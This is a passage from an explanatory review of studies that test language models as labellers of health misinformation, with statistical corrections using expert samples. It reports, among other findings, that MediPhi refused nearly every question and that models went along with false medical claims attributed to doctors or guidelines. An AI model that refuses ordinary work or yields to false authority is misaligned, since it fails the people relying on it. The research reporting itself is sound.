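Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Identification of Online Health Information Using Large Pretrained Language Models*. They collected 2,708 health claims from Tencent Fact Check, a Chinese platform that compares rumours with official sources such as the World Health Organization, and used the platform's verdicts as reference labels. The platform had judged 75% of the claims false. GPT-4, Ernie Bot and Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, each scored about 87%, and GPT-3.5 scored 82%. Labelling every claim false would have scored 75%, so the best models made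 about half as many errors as that rule.

All four models were wrong on the same 66 claims, whereas only about one would be expected if their errors were independent. A vote among the models would not have corrected any of the 66. The rate of shared errors was highest for claims about food and the nutrition of mothers and infants. Tan and colleagues think models pick up popular health beliefs that have no scientific support. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. All four models accepted the claim that water left over from washing rice "can be used for beauty", which the platform calls false. Whether it is false depends on how much benefit "beauty" implies, much as the verdict on pineapple juice did for the clinicians who checked patients' claims on Reddit.

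The prompt may have caused a few errors too. In the published English version, the model has to assess whether the claim "is a rumor" and return true or false, so "true" would literally mean the claim is a rumour. An example in the prompt shows that the researchers meant the opposite, but a model could still have answered the literal question.

GPT-4 and Spark had almost the same accuracy on the rumours, but differed more in a smaller test in the same study. Two researchers rated the strength of the evidence behind 52 items with GRADE, a scale that doctors use to judge medical evidence. GPT-4's ratings agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.58 and Spark's at 0.31, so a model's accuracy on well-known rumours does not show how well it judges evidence.

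In the third Chinese study, *Detection of Medical Misinformation in Hemangioma Patient Education* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), specialists labelled the claims themselves. The study used 82 statements about hemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels) and related conditions, taken from social media, medical websites, guidelines and journals. Two specialists labelled each statement without seeing its source or each other's answers, and a third settled disagreements. They classed 47 statements as rumours and 35 as accurate.

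The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had an accuracy of 0.963, and GPT-4o had about 0.910. Wang and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek-R1 was better, but the gap is only four or five statements. Even if it was five and GPT-4o also made every error that DeepSeek-R1 made, which is the pattern most favourable to DeepSeek-R1, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. A second comparison gives stronger evidence. Two medical experts, who did not know which model had written each answer, rated DeepSeek-R1's answers to rumours 4.39 out of 5 and GPT-4o's 3.96. GPT-4o tended to hedge, for example on the claim that sunlight makes hemangiomas worse, which the specialists had labelled a rumour.

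The studies differ a great deal in who decided what was false and in how easy it was to score well.

| Material | Source of the reference labels | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of giving the same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 English Facebook posts | Two annotators, neither a clinician | 93% | 98% |
| 189 Spanish Facebook posts | Three annotators, one with a public health background | 93% | 99% |
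| 30 Chinese rumours and true statements | Official rumour-refuting platform | 100% | 67% |
| 2,708 Chinese health claims | Tencent Fact Check | 87% | 75% |
| 82 statements on hemangiomas | Three specialists | 96% | 57% |
| 74 Japanese YouTube videos | One of the researchers | 90.5% | 86.5% |

The models did best on short, self-contained statements. On the Facebook posts and videos, which are closer to what a researcher would find in a corpus, the best model did barely better than giving the same answer every time, or did worse.

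### What shortening does to a Japanese transcript

In Wake and colleagues' study of Japanese videos, a model missed far more fake videos when it received a summary instead of the full transcript. Researchers shorten transcripts mainly to save money, since companies charge for every word a model processes.

Ten crowd workers found 921 videos on alternative medicine, COVID-19, cancer treatment, HPV vaccines and monosodium glutamate, a flavouring. The researchers kept only videos with transcripts of at least 10,000 Japanese characters. They also dropped videos that were mainly opinion, because these were hard to call true or false. As with the cancer posts on Reddit, the test left out some of the hardest cases.

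Shortening the transcripts changed how often the model answered "fake" overall. It labelled 93% of the 74 videos fake when given full transcripts, 80% when given only the medical sentences, 72% when given retrieved excerpts and 46% when given summaries. The true share was 86%, so a researcher who relied on summaries would have underestimated the share of fake videos by almost half.

Words expressing certainty and doubt both became rarer in the summaries, although Wake and colleagues had expected summaries to make speakers sound more certain. Style changed more, with conversational hedges (the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder") falling by about four fifths while formal ones such as "it is considered that" became more common. Emotional words fell by about a fifth. Like the summaries, the retrieved excerpts had a higher share of technical terms.

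Style can't fully explain the missed videos. The model missed more fake videos when given the extracted medical sentences than when given the full transcripts, even though the extracts kept the speakers' own words and nearly the same style. Lost content is the likelier cause there, since the extraction was so incomplete. Nobody tested the effect of style separately, for instance by putting the hedges back into a summary. The summaries came from a small, 7-billion-parameter version of the Chinese model Qwen2, and a stronger model might keep more of the false claims.

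*VaxGuard* (2025) tested models on vaccine misinformation written by other models and found that detection became less accurate as the texts grew longer. This does not contradict the Japanese result, because *VaxGuard* compared different texts of different lengths, while the Japanese study compared a long text with shortened versions of the same text. A long transcript may be harder to label than a short post but easier to label than its own summary.

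### Claims that the models may have seen before

Sites that refute rumours publish each claim next to its verdict. Language models are trained on text from the web, so a model's training data may already include the claims it is tested on, along with their verdicts. The model's score would then partly measure memory and would poorly predict how well it labels claims that nobody has checked yet.

Some evidence supports the worry that models recall answers from their training data. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 but 49% on more recent ones, which appeared after its training data ended. In *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* (Chen, Wass and colleagues, 2026), thirteen models answered questions about vaccines. They did best on common misconceptions (93% correct), which people have refuted thousands of times online,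 and worst on subjects such as doses and schedules (82.5%). But the 2,708 Chinese claims can't have tested only memory, because even the best models got 13% of them wrong.

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found the opposite pattern in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They gave five models 61,514 claims in 30 languages that fact-checkers had already judged. GPT-4o's accuracy was 73% on claims from before its training data ended and 80% on later ones. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 66% to 80%. Saju and colleagues suggest that the companies may have continued to train these models on newer material. The models may also rely on how a claim sounds, which would work on new claims as well as old ones, or the later claims may have been easier. GPT-4o also declined to judge 43% of all the claims, which is too many for labelling a corpus.

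The date of a claim is a poor sign of whether it is new. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined fact-checks published after the models' training data ended and still found signs that the models knew the answers, because many of the claims concerned older facts. In 2023, the platform posted the rumours that were used to test GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, but people had been arguing about milk, spinach and drinking more water long before then.

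Web search brings back the same problem. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) compared a fact-checking model that could use only evidence from before each claim with one that could also use later evidence, which often includes the fact-check itself. Later evidence raised the score from 0.782 to 0.844 on 2,513 claims. For 54% of the claims, the researchers found no earlier evidence. Someone labelling posts in the first weeks of an outbreak would often have no earlier evidence either, and could honestly label those posts only as "unverified".

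The opioid myths on YouTube are old and well documented, so a test on debunked claims resembles the task of labelling them. Such a test is much less informative about claims concerning a new drug or disease. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that models often accepted false claims that sounded plausible, as effective new rumours do.

Reference labels can also go out of date. In 2025 the international society that classifies hemangiomas and similar conditions revised its terms, and doctors now class what patients still call a "cavernous hemangioma" as a venous malformation. A model trained on older text might use the old terms and give a post a label that would have been correct a few years earlier.

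### The same claims in different languages

A model that does well in English may do worse in another language, but comparing scores from different studies cannot show this because the claims also differ. In a test by Saju and colleagues, GPT-3.5's error rate was 12.5% in Dutch and 49.9% in Serbian. Each language had its own claims from its own fact-checkers, so the Serbian claims may have been harder.

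Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested the same claims in 21 languages. They took 1,975 statements about food and health that British or EU regulators had authorised, such as what a given nutrient does for the body, and translated them from English with GPT-4o mini. Seven models then judged whether the evidence supported each statement. Average accuracy was about 97% in English and 98% in Portuguese, but 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. It tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English. To check the translations, they had the same model translate them back into English, and the results were close to the originals.

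All of the statements were true, so the test measured only how often a model wrongly rejects a true claim. This is the error that matters most when misinformation is rare. Suppose 2% of posts in both English and Persian contain misinformation and a model catches all of it. With the error rates above, it would flag about 5% of the English posts and 13% of the Persian ones. A researcher who had checked the model only in English would report that misinformation was about two and a half times as common in Persian, even though the true rates were equal.

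Chen and colleagues found smaller differences. On their full set of 1,886 multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese, but the researchers had compiled the questions separately for each language. When they gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 the same 100 questions in all three languages, the differences were no longer statistically significant. A hundred questions are too few to detect a gap of a few points. These were also two of the strongest models tested, and weaker ones may differ more. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88% on the English questions and 46% on the Chinese ones.

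The Spanish average doesn't show that the models did much worse with one prompt. With a plain question, or with worked examples added, they scored 90% in Spanish, higher than in English. When the prompt told them to reason step by step, the Spanish score fell to 71%, while the English score stayed at 86%. A team that chose its prompt using English questions would have missed this drop.

Other evidence also suggests that models' answers change with the language. Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?*, asked models the same health questions in English, German, Turkish and Chinese and found significant inconsistencies. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that small models detected health misinformation unevenly across English and Bangla, although one, Qwen3-8B, was consistent.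 When Luo and colleagues retested GPT-4 in English and Chinese on the three items it had got wrong, it got them wrong in both languages, so the choice of language did not cause those errors.

Translated claims leave out much of what makes real posts hard to label. In *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026), medical experts and 20 models labelled the same Portuguese WhatsApp messages about vaccines. Eighteen models wrongly flagged one angry political message that the experts had cleared, and 17 wrongly flagged another. The words "scientists" and "revelations" also led to false positives. The models tended to miss short insinuations, such as speculation about whether "some vaccine" had gone wrong. A list of translated nutrition claims contains no anger or insinuation, and people express both differently in each language and country.

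As with the different kinds of search on TikTok, the solution is to check each group separately, here with a sample of real posts in every language. This takes little time for a small corpus. GPT-4 flagged only 58 Spanish posts in Tarrant County. At three minutes each, a Spanish-speaking clinician could have read them all in about three hours, and the study would have had an exact count of the false alarms instead of an estimate from 25 posts.

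## False medical claims in clinical notes and social media posts: when wording changes the verdict

Wording may also change a model's label within a single language. Omar, Sorin and colleagues tested this in a benchmark published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They gave language models false medical claims in hospital notes, social media posts and invented case descriptions, and counted how often the models accepted the claims.

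### One false claim in each text

The hospital notes were real discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians inserted one fabricated recommendation into each note. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai. The social media texts were 140 pieces of misinformation that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on public forums. Physicians also wrote 300 short clinical scenarios.

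The press release gives nine models and over a million prompts, but *Large language models and misinformation*, a comment from *The Lancet* reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The larger figures are probably right, since other accounts of the article also give them. The models included GPT-4o, versions of Llama and Gemma, and several models with extra medical training.

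Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, when the question was neutral, the models accepted the false claim in 46.1% of cases with discharge notes and 8.9% with social media posts. Acceptance was also low for the scenarios. Science-Based Medicine gives a pooled rate of 32%, which mostly reflects the notes. If the scenarios had a rate close to that of the posts, the notes would have made up about 60% of the cases.

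Every text contained a false claim, so the acceptance rate is the share of misinformation that the models missed. Their sensitivity was 0.54 on the notes and 0.91 on the posts. The benchmark can't measure specificity, so a model that called every text false would get a perfect score. MediPhi, a medical model, had an acceptance rate of 0% only because it refused nearly every question.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted fewer than 25%. The small Gemma-3-4B accepted up to 64%, and GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. But the mid-sized gpt-oss-20B had the lowest acceptance rate of any model that gave usable answers. Models with medical training did worse than general ones.

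### Different claims as well as different wording

Mount Sinai's researchers conclude that a claim's wording affects these models more than whether the claim is correct. The gap between notes and posts is weak evidence for this, because the two sets contained different claims. Physicians invented the false recommendations in the notes, whereas the posts repeated rumours already in circulation. Science-Based Medicine therefore misdescribes the posts when it calls them the same claims in a casual style.

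The rumours, such as one about inserting garlic into the rectum and another about mammograms, were probably easier to recognise than the false recommendations inserted into clinical notes. The models' training data may include refutations of them, as with the rumours from Chinese fact-checking sites. Few people are likely to have refuted one of the inserted recommendations, which was to dissolve a particular laxative in hot water to "activate" it. If the models received the whole note, they also had to find the false sentence, the step that made whole pregnancy videos harder to label than single passages.

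A fairer test keeps the claim the same and changes only its apparent source. Omar and colleagues did something similar by rewording the question in ten ways, each based on a logical fallacy. Most versions lowered acceptance or left it about the same. Telling the model that many people supported the claim lowered acceptance the most, by almost 20 percentage points. Two versions raised acceptance slightly. Crediting the claim to a senior clinician raised it from 32% to 35%, and warning that ignoring the claim could have serious consequences (a "slippery slope" argument) raised it to 34%. Neither version made a material difference on social media texts.

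An increase of three points could come from the form of the question. In the examples that Science-Based Medicine prints, the neutral prompt asks whether a recommendation contains incorrect information, while the authority prompt asks whether it is correct. A model with a slight tendency to answer "yes" would reject more claims under the neutral prompt and accept more under the authority prompt, regardless of who endorsed them.

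### A specialist's word against a patient's

Two later studies tested the effect of authority on newer models. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice medical questions, then asked them again with one false sentence added in support of a wrong answer. The sentence was a plain statement, a patient's belief, or a quotation from an official source such as a guideline. The researchers assigned these forms at random, so differences in their effects can't come from differences in the claims. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

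In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a physician described in the prompt as anything from a medical student to a specialist suggested a wrong answer.

| Test | Source of the false claim | Model went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues, 20 models | No source given | 32% |
| | Senior clinician | 35% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 11 model configurations | Patient | 18.5% |
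| | No source given | 65.2% |
| | Guideline or other official document | 69.5% |
| *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, GPT-4o | Medical student | 5.9% |
| | Specialist | 16.7% |
| The same test, Claude Sonnet 5 | Medical student | 5.6% |
| | Specialist | 14.9% |

The rates in *MedMisBench* are high partly because they count only questions the model had first answered correctly, and partly because the added sentence was often the only evidence in the prompt. When the prompt also contained a true statement supporting the right answer, the models switched to a wrong answer in 18.7% of cases instead of 51.5%.

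In the first two tests, citing an official source raised the rate by only three or four points compared with a claim with no source, while presenting the claim as the patient's belief lowered it by 47 points. Models therefore seem to discount what patients say more than they defer to doctors. This should help when they label patients' posts, but a false claim stated as plain fact would get little more scrutiny than one attributed to a doctor.

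More reasoning didn't reliably help. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to a medium setting lowered its rate from 39.6% to 36.1%, but a similar change raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate from 37.5% to 54.0%. Web search lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on the hardest questions from 81.5% to 16.1%, although it hadn't improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels on pregnancy advice. A warning that the added text might be false reduced the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested.

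These results come from exam questions and diagnoses. Nobody seems to have tested newer models on the same comparison of hospital notes with social media posts.

### Doubt that also falls on true claims

A warning or a suspicious-looking phrase may make a model reject more claims, including true ones. Omar and colleagues couldn't detect this because they tested no true claims. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested both true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and added a real or invented citation to each.

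Without a citation, Claude Haiku 4.5 made errors on 17% of the false claims and 32% of the true ones. Adding an invented citation lowered the error rate on false claims to about 10% and raised it on true claims to 47%. In a labelling task, this would mean higher sensitivity and much lower specificity. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 changed in the same way, but two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim. Larger models weren't more resistant, and the prestige of the cited journal made little difference. Some of the doubt was reasonable, since half of the citations came from a different field than the claim.

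Models also flag too many correct texts in formal medical prose. In *MedFact* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025), three licensed medical professionals labelled 2,116 Chinese texts, mostly from an unpublished medical encyclopedia. Half contained a single error. The best of the 20 models had an F1 of 0.714 for spotting texts with errors, and the professionals averaged 0.752. Flagging every text would have scored 0.667, about the same as GPT-4o (0.674). The test understates the models' ability, because the researchers removed texts that all seven of their screening models labelled correctly. When several copies of a model debated each text, they found more errors but also flagged more correct texts.

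### What a test on informal posts would miss

Suppose a corpus contains 500 posts with misinformation, 400 in a chatty style and 100 that read like a doctor's advice. If a model had the same sensitivities as on Omar and colleagues' posts and notes, it would flag 364 of the chatty posts and 54 of the others. The clinical-style posts would make up 20% of the misinformation, but 13% of what the model flagged and 56% of what it missed. A researcher who had tested the model only on chatty posts would report a sensitivity of 0.91, when the true figure was 0.84, and would conclude that most misinformation comes from laypeople.

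The gap would be smaller with a strong model such as GPT-4o, and part of it comes from the difference in claims. But if a model that accepts polished falsehoods also helps choose the test posts, as models did in the Reddit cancer study, it can leave those falsehoods out of its own test.

Researchers can check for this with a small sample. If the true sensitivity for clinical-sounding misinformation were 0.54, 30 examples would give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.70, clearly below 0.91. The examples should come from a source that doesn't depend on the labelling model, such as the accounts of clinics and supplement sellers. Researchers could also write 30 known false claims in both styles and compare the labels, which would separate the effect of style from that of content.

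### Prompts that give the model an identity

The wording of the prompt matters too. Haupt, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT’s Misinformation Detection Accuracy*, using GPT-3.5 on 36 tweets about COVID-19, 12 of which contained misinformation. They told the model to answer as a person with a given education, home, political view, religion and personality, and ran every combination 30 times.

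| Identity in the prompt | Misinformation flagged | Tweets correcting a falsehood wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Political view only | 19.2% | 2.5% |
| All five traits | 29.3% | 10.8% |

The model flagged "Btw hydroxychloroquine cures Covid" in 28 of 30 runs when it had no identity, but never when it was given a liberal or conservative one. Identities mostly made the model less likely to flag anything, rather than simply making it adopt the politics of its role. With all five traits, it flagged 30.4% of the misinformation when playing a conservative and 28.1% when playing a liberal.

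The averages depend on only 12 tweets. When the prompt included no identity, GPT-3.5 flagged nine of them in at least two thirds of the runs and the other three almost never. One of the three was a sarcastic list of hydroxychloroquine's "side effects", such as "feelings of rational thought".

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a current model, so it is now mainly of historical interest. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that assigned personalities also change models' labels for hate speech. Haupt and colleagues didn't test a professional role, such as the public health expert in the opioid study's prompt. Researchers who want to use one can test its effect by running the prompt with and without it on their expert-labelled posts.

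### Students and GPT-4 on 61 posts

In 2026, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, in *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, compared four older OpenAI models with a panel of 18 university students. The posts came from X and covered misinformation in general, with labels derived from fact-checkers' verdicts. The panel's accuracy was 70.1%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model, scored 65.6% with a plain prompt, 68.9% with worked examples and 72.1% when told to reason step by step. (The abstract gives 67.2% for the last of these.)

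Those percentages correspond to 40, 42 and 44 correct answers on 61 posts. Since 44 of the posts contained misinformation, always answering "misinformation" would have done as well as the best prompt. The panel did no better than that, although the researchers had chosen its members partly for how well they matched the same labels. In the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo recognised only five of the 17 accurate posts.

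Wojtczak and colleagues call the gain from step-by-step reasoning statistically significant, but it amounts to four posts. Even if the step-by-step prompt corrected four labels and spoiled none, two equally good prompts would produce a result this one-sided one time in eight. The same instruction had lowered scores on vaccine questions in Spanish. The choice of prompt can also alter a study's statistical conclusions, even when accuracy barely changes.

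One post recommended raw vegetable juice as a treatment for serious illness. The students tended to call it misinformation, but the models missed it, apparently treating it as a personal story. The models also missed a doubtful claim about pregnancy that its writer had phrased as surprise. The researchers picked these posts because every model had done badly on them, so they don't show how often such errors happen. They do show that models can miss misinformation in informal posts, despite the models' good results on Omar and colleagues' social media texts.

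### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

Wojtczak and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.72 on questions about a post's content, such as its factual accuracy and logic, but 0.33 on questions about the writer's intent, where the models were sometimes confident and wrong. The researchers conclude that confidence is a useful guide only on simple questions.

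The published p-values suggest that each correlation comes from about 20 data points. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 for content and from −0.1 to 0.7 for intent, so the evidence that the two correlations differ is weak.

Research on newer models is less encouraging about stated confidence, though it doesn't concern health posts. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was uninformative in all seven frontier models it tested. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that a measure combining the model's internal probabilities with the consistency of its reasoning was better calibrated than stated confidence on three fact-checking datasets.

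This supports the opioid researchers' decision to use the small model's probabilities to identify doubtful videos to pass on, instead of asking the model how sure it was. Some companies don't reveal those probabilities, and running a prompt several times is a weak substitute, because most models tend to give the same answer each time, even on cases where physicians disagree.

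## Thirty-seven labelling tasks repeated with 18 models: what label errors do to a study's conclusions

Most of the health studies stop once a model's labels match the experts' well enough. But researchers label posts to answer a question, such as whether one kind of search returns more misinformation than another, and a model can label nearly every post correctly and still lead to the wrong answer. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often models' labels change a study's conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, had 18 models label the texts again, and ran the same statistical tests on the human and model labels. The conclusion changed for about 31% of the hypotheses with the strongest models and for half of them with the smallest. They use "hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion through the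 choice of model or prompt, by accident or on purpose.

### The same test on human and model labels

The texts include tweets, news articles, jokes from Reddit, party manifestos and essays that 11-year-olds wrote in 1969. Every hypothesis compares two groups of texts. One, for example, is that the manifestos of Britain's Conservative Party contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour's. Baumann and colleagues tested each hypothesis on the human labels, using a logistic regression and the usual 5% threshold for significance. They then repeated the test on each model's labels, using five to seven prompts per task. Testing the 2,361 hypotheses took 13 million labels and 1.4 million regressions.

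A model's labels can mislead a researcher in four ways. The table gives the rate of each for GPT-4o, Meta's smallest Llama model, and randomly assigned labels.

| Error | What the researcher reports | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | A difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed effect (Type II) | No difference where the human labels show one | 32% | 59% | 93% |
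| Reversed effect (Type S) | A difference in the wrong direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | The right direction, but a size that is off by this much on average | 41% | 77% | not given |
| Overall | Half the sum of the first three rows | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall rate is the chance of a wrong conclusion if half of the hypotheses describe a real difference. The false-positive rate is more useful to a researcher whose hypotheses are mostly wrong.

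Random labels seldom produce false positives, because random mistakes fall equally on both groups and so hide differences instead of creating them. GPT-4o produced three times as many false positives as random labels did, which suggests that its mistakes often fell more heavily on one group. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that even a model with 95% accuracy can distort a result by any amount if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. In a comparison of languages, for example, the errors would be related to language if the model rejected more true claims in Persian than in English.

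Baumann and colleagues found that accurate labels can still lead to wrong conclusions. When models labelled whether a child's essay mentioned being a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses.

### Whether the human labels deserve to be the standard

A conclusion counts as wrong here if it differs from the one based on the human labels, but those labels also contain errors. Dallas Card raises this objection in the blog post *Language Model Hacking* and adds that a strong model may well be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who labelled some of the datasets.

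A difference in significance can also be trivial. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed effect, although the two estimates may be almost the same. They therefore also tested whether the estimates differed. For GPT-4o, the estimates differed significantly in 61% of the wrong conclusions, so perhaps a fifth of all hypotheses had a wrong conclusion that was more than a borderline case. But the estimates also differed significantly in 28% of the conclusions counted as correct.

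Card also questions the hypotheses. Only 48% came from information about the texts, such as the author's gender or party. Baumann and colleagues generated the rest automatically, by comparing long texts with short ones, texts with and without a certain word, or random halves of a dataset. A model may react to the word itself, which would create a difference unrelated to the category. This is a fair criticism of the averages, but health researchers make similar comparisons. In the TikTok audit, for example, the videos from alternative-medicine searches have their own vocabulary.

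The study's finding that models were no safer on tasks where people agreed more is weaker than it looks, because Baumann and colleagues removed the texts on which annotators disagreed. Most of the tasks with several annotators were left with perfect agreement, so there was little variation in agreement with which to detect a relationship.

### From jokes to health headlines

Error rates varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion for 2% of the hypotheses about which jokes people found funny, and for 7% of those about whether a bill in the US Congress concerned the economy. For the smallest Llama model, the figures were 37% and 51%. On other tasks, larger models did hardly any better. Labels for whether statements in machine-written biographies were supported led to the wrong conclusion about 60% of the time, whatever the model's size.

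Nearly all of the tasks concern politics or social life. The exception is a set of about 10,000 headlines on Covid-19, cancer and climate change, which the models had to label as misinformation or not. Each of the 18 models was wrong for between 34% and 40% of the 35 hypotheses. GPT-4o, at 39%, did slightly worse than the smallest Llama, at 35%. Perhaps a better model doesn't help much here because a headline seldom contains enough information to tell whether the article is false.

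The 31% rate can't be applied to health studies, because it depends on the task, the number of texts and the size of the differences. Label errors are much less likely to erase a wide gap, such as the one between alternative-medicine and medical searches on TikTok, than a small one. But errors that lean towards one group distort a comparison in any subject, including health.

### Why prompts matter little on average and a great deal in one study

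Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find what predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variation, the task for 21% and the model's F1 for 8%. Features of the prompt accounted for about 0.1%.

That figure covers only whether the prompt included examples and whether it was detailed or brief. The regression also held F1 constant, so if a better prompt made the labels more accurate, it attributed that benefit to accuracy, not to the prompt. All the predictors together explained just 15% of the variation. The exact wording can still matter a lot. For the same model, the best and worst prompts differed by more than ten percentage points in F1 on average. A paraphrase may push one hypothesis over the threshold and another below it, and those changes largely cancel out in an average over 2,361 hypotheses.

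A dishonest researcher needs only one convenient result and can ignore the average. With 18 models and at least five prompts, each task offered at least 90 combinations to choose from.

| What a researcher could produce by choosing a model and prompt | Any of the 18 models | Only the seven best |
|---|---|---|
| A significant difference where the human labels show none | 94% of hypotheses | 70% |
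| No difference where the human labels show one | 98% | 68% |
| A significant difference in the wrong direction | 68% | 20% |

Much of this would happen with any method that allows so many attempts. If each of the 35 combinations of seven models and five prompts had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 83%. Card therefore regards the problem as a special case of p-hacking, the old practice of trying analyses until one is significant. Language models make it cheaper, since all of the study's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini labels cost about $520.

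### Correcting an estimate with a random expert sample

Expert labels can remove the bias from an estimate even if the model is biased. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the basic version of a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected estimate = model's average over the corpus + average of (expert label − model label) in a random sample

Each label is 1 for misinformation and 0 for anything else. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias.

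Suppose a model flags 5% of 100,000 posts, and clinicians label a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 posts. In this sample, the model wrongly flags 12 posts and misses four. Each wrong flag contributes 0 − 1 = −1 to the second term and each miss contributes +1, so the average difference is (4 − 12) / 1,000 = −0.008. The corrected estimate is 5% − 0.8% = 4.2%.

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 1,000 posts. The differences have a variance of 0.016 − 0.008² = 0.0159, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0000159. The model's average over 100,000 posts adds only 0.05 × 0.95 / 100,000 = 0.0000005. The square root of the sum is 0.4 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 0.8 points.

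The clinicians' labels alone would also give an estimate. If the model flags 50 of the 1,000 posts, 38 of them correctly, the clinicians find those 38 cases plus 4 that the model missed, which is 42 cases, again 4.2%. But the margin is 1.2 points, because it depends on how much the labels vary from post to post (0.042 × 0.958 = 0.040) instead of on how often the model and the clinicians differ. To reach 0.8 points without the model, the clinicians would have to label about 2,450 posts. Using the model would save them about 73 hours at three minutes a post.

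Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this method does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the model's errors must be rare compared with the category being measured. If the model had wrongly flagged 60 posts in the sample instead of 12, the margin of error would have been 1.5 points, and the researchers would have done better to ignore the model's labels.

A refinement reduces this risk by giving the model's labels a weight, usually written λ (lambda). According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is then

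λ × (model's average on the posts no expert labelled) + average of (expert label − λ × model label) in the sample

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the clinicians' labels, and at λ = 1 it is essentially the basic method. It is unbiased for any weight λ fixed in advance, and with the best weight its margin of error is no wider than the one from the clinicians' labels alone.

| Model's errors in the 1,000 posts | Clinicians alone | Basic correction | Best weight |
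|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong flags, 4 misses | ±1.2 points | ±0.8 | ±0.7 (λ about 0.76) |
| 60 wrong flags, 4 misses | ±1.2 points | ±1.5 | ±1.0 (λ about 0.38) |

In practice, researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same small set of expert labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that in some practical settings the weighted method does worse than the experts' labels alone, and that its confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

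The Reddit cancer study shows how little a model may add when it misses many cases. The experts' results suggest that in 1,000 random posts from that corpus, the model would flag about 13, three of them wrongly, and miss about 12. The corrected estimate would be 2.2%, plus or minus 0.8 points, compared with a margin of 0.9 points from the experts' labels alone. Labelling such a sample would have taken about 50 hours at three minutes a post, and would have shown that both published estimates, 6% and 1.3%, were probably wrong.

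Researchers can also work out in advance how many expert labels they need. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and a package for the statistical software R. In the worked example, clinicians would have to label about 2,600 posts for a margin of half a point, compared with 6,200 without the model.

### Posts chosen with known probabilities

The formula works with a random sample because the model makes about the same share of errors there as in the corpus, but an enriched sample has a different share. Suppose the clinicians instead label 500 of the 5,000 flagged posts and 500 of the 95,000 others. At the error rates above, they will find about 120 wrong flags and two misses. The average difference is (2 − 120) / 1,000, or −11.8%, and the corrected estimate is 5% − 11.8% = −6.8%.

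The researchers can correct for this because they know how they chose the posts. Flagged posts had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each one selected represents 10 posts, and unflagged posts had a 1 in 190 chance, so each represents 190. The 120 wrong flags therefore represent 1,200 posts and the two misses represent 380. The model flagged 5,000 posts, so the estimate is 5,000 − 1,200 + 380 = 4,180 posts, or 4.2%. The margin is about 0.6 points, narrower than with a purely random sample, but it is unreliable because it depends heavily on the two missed posts, which each count 190 times.

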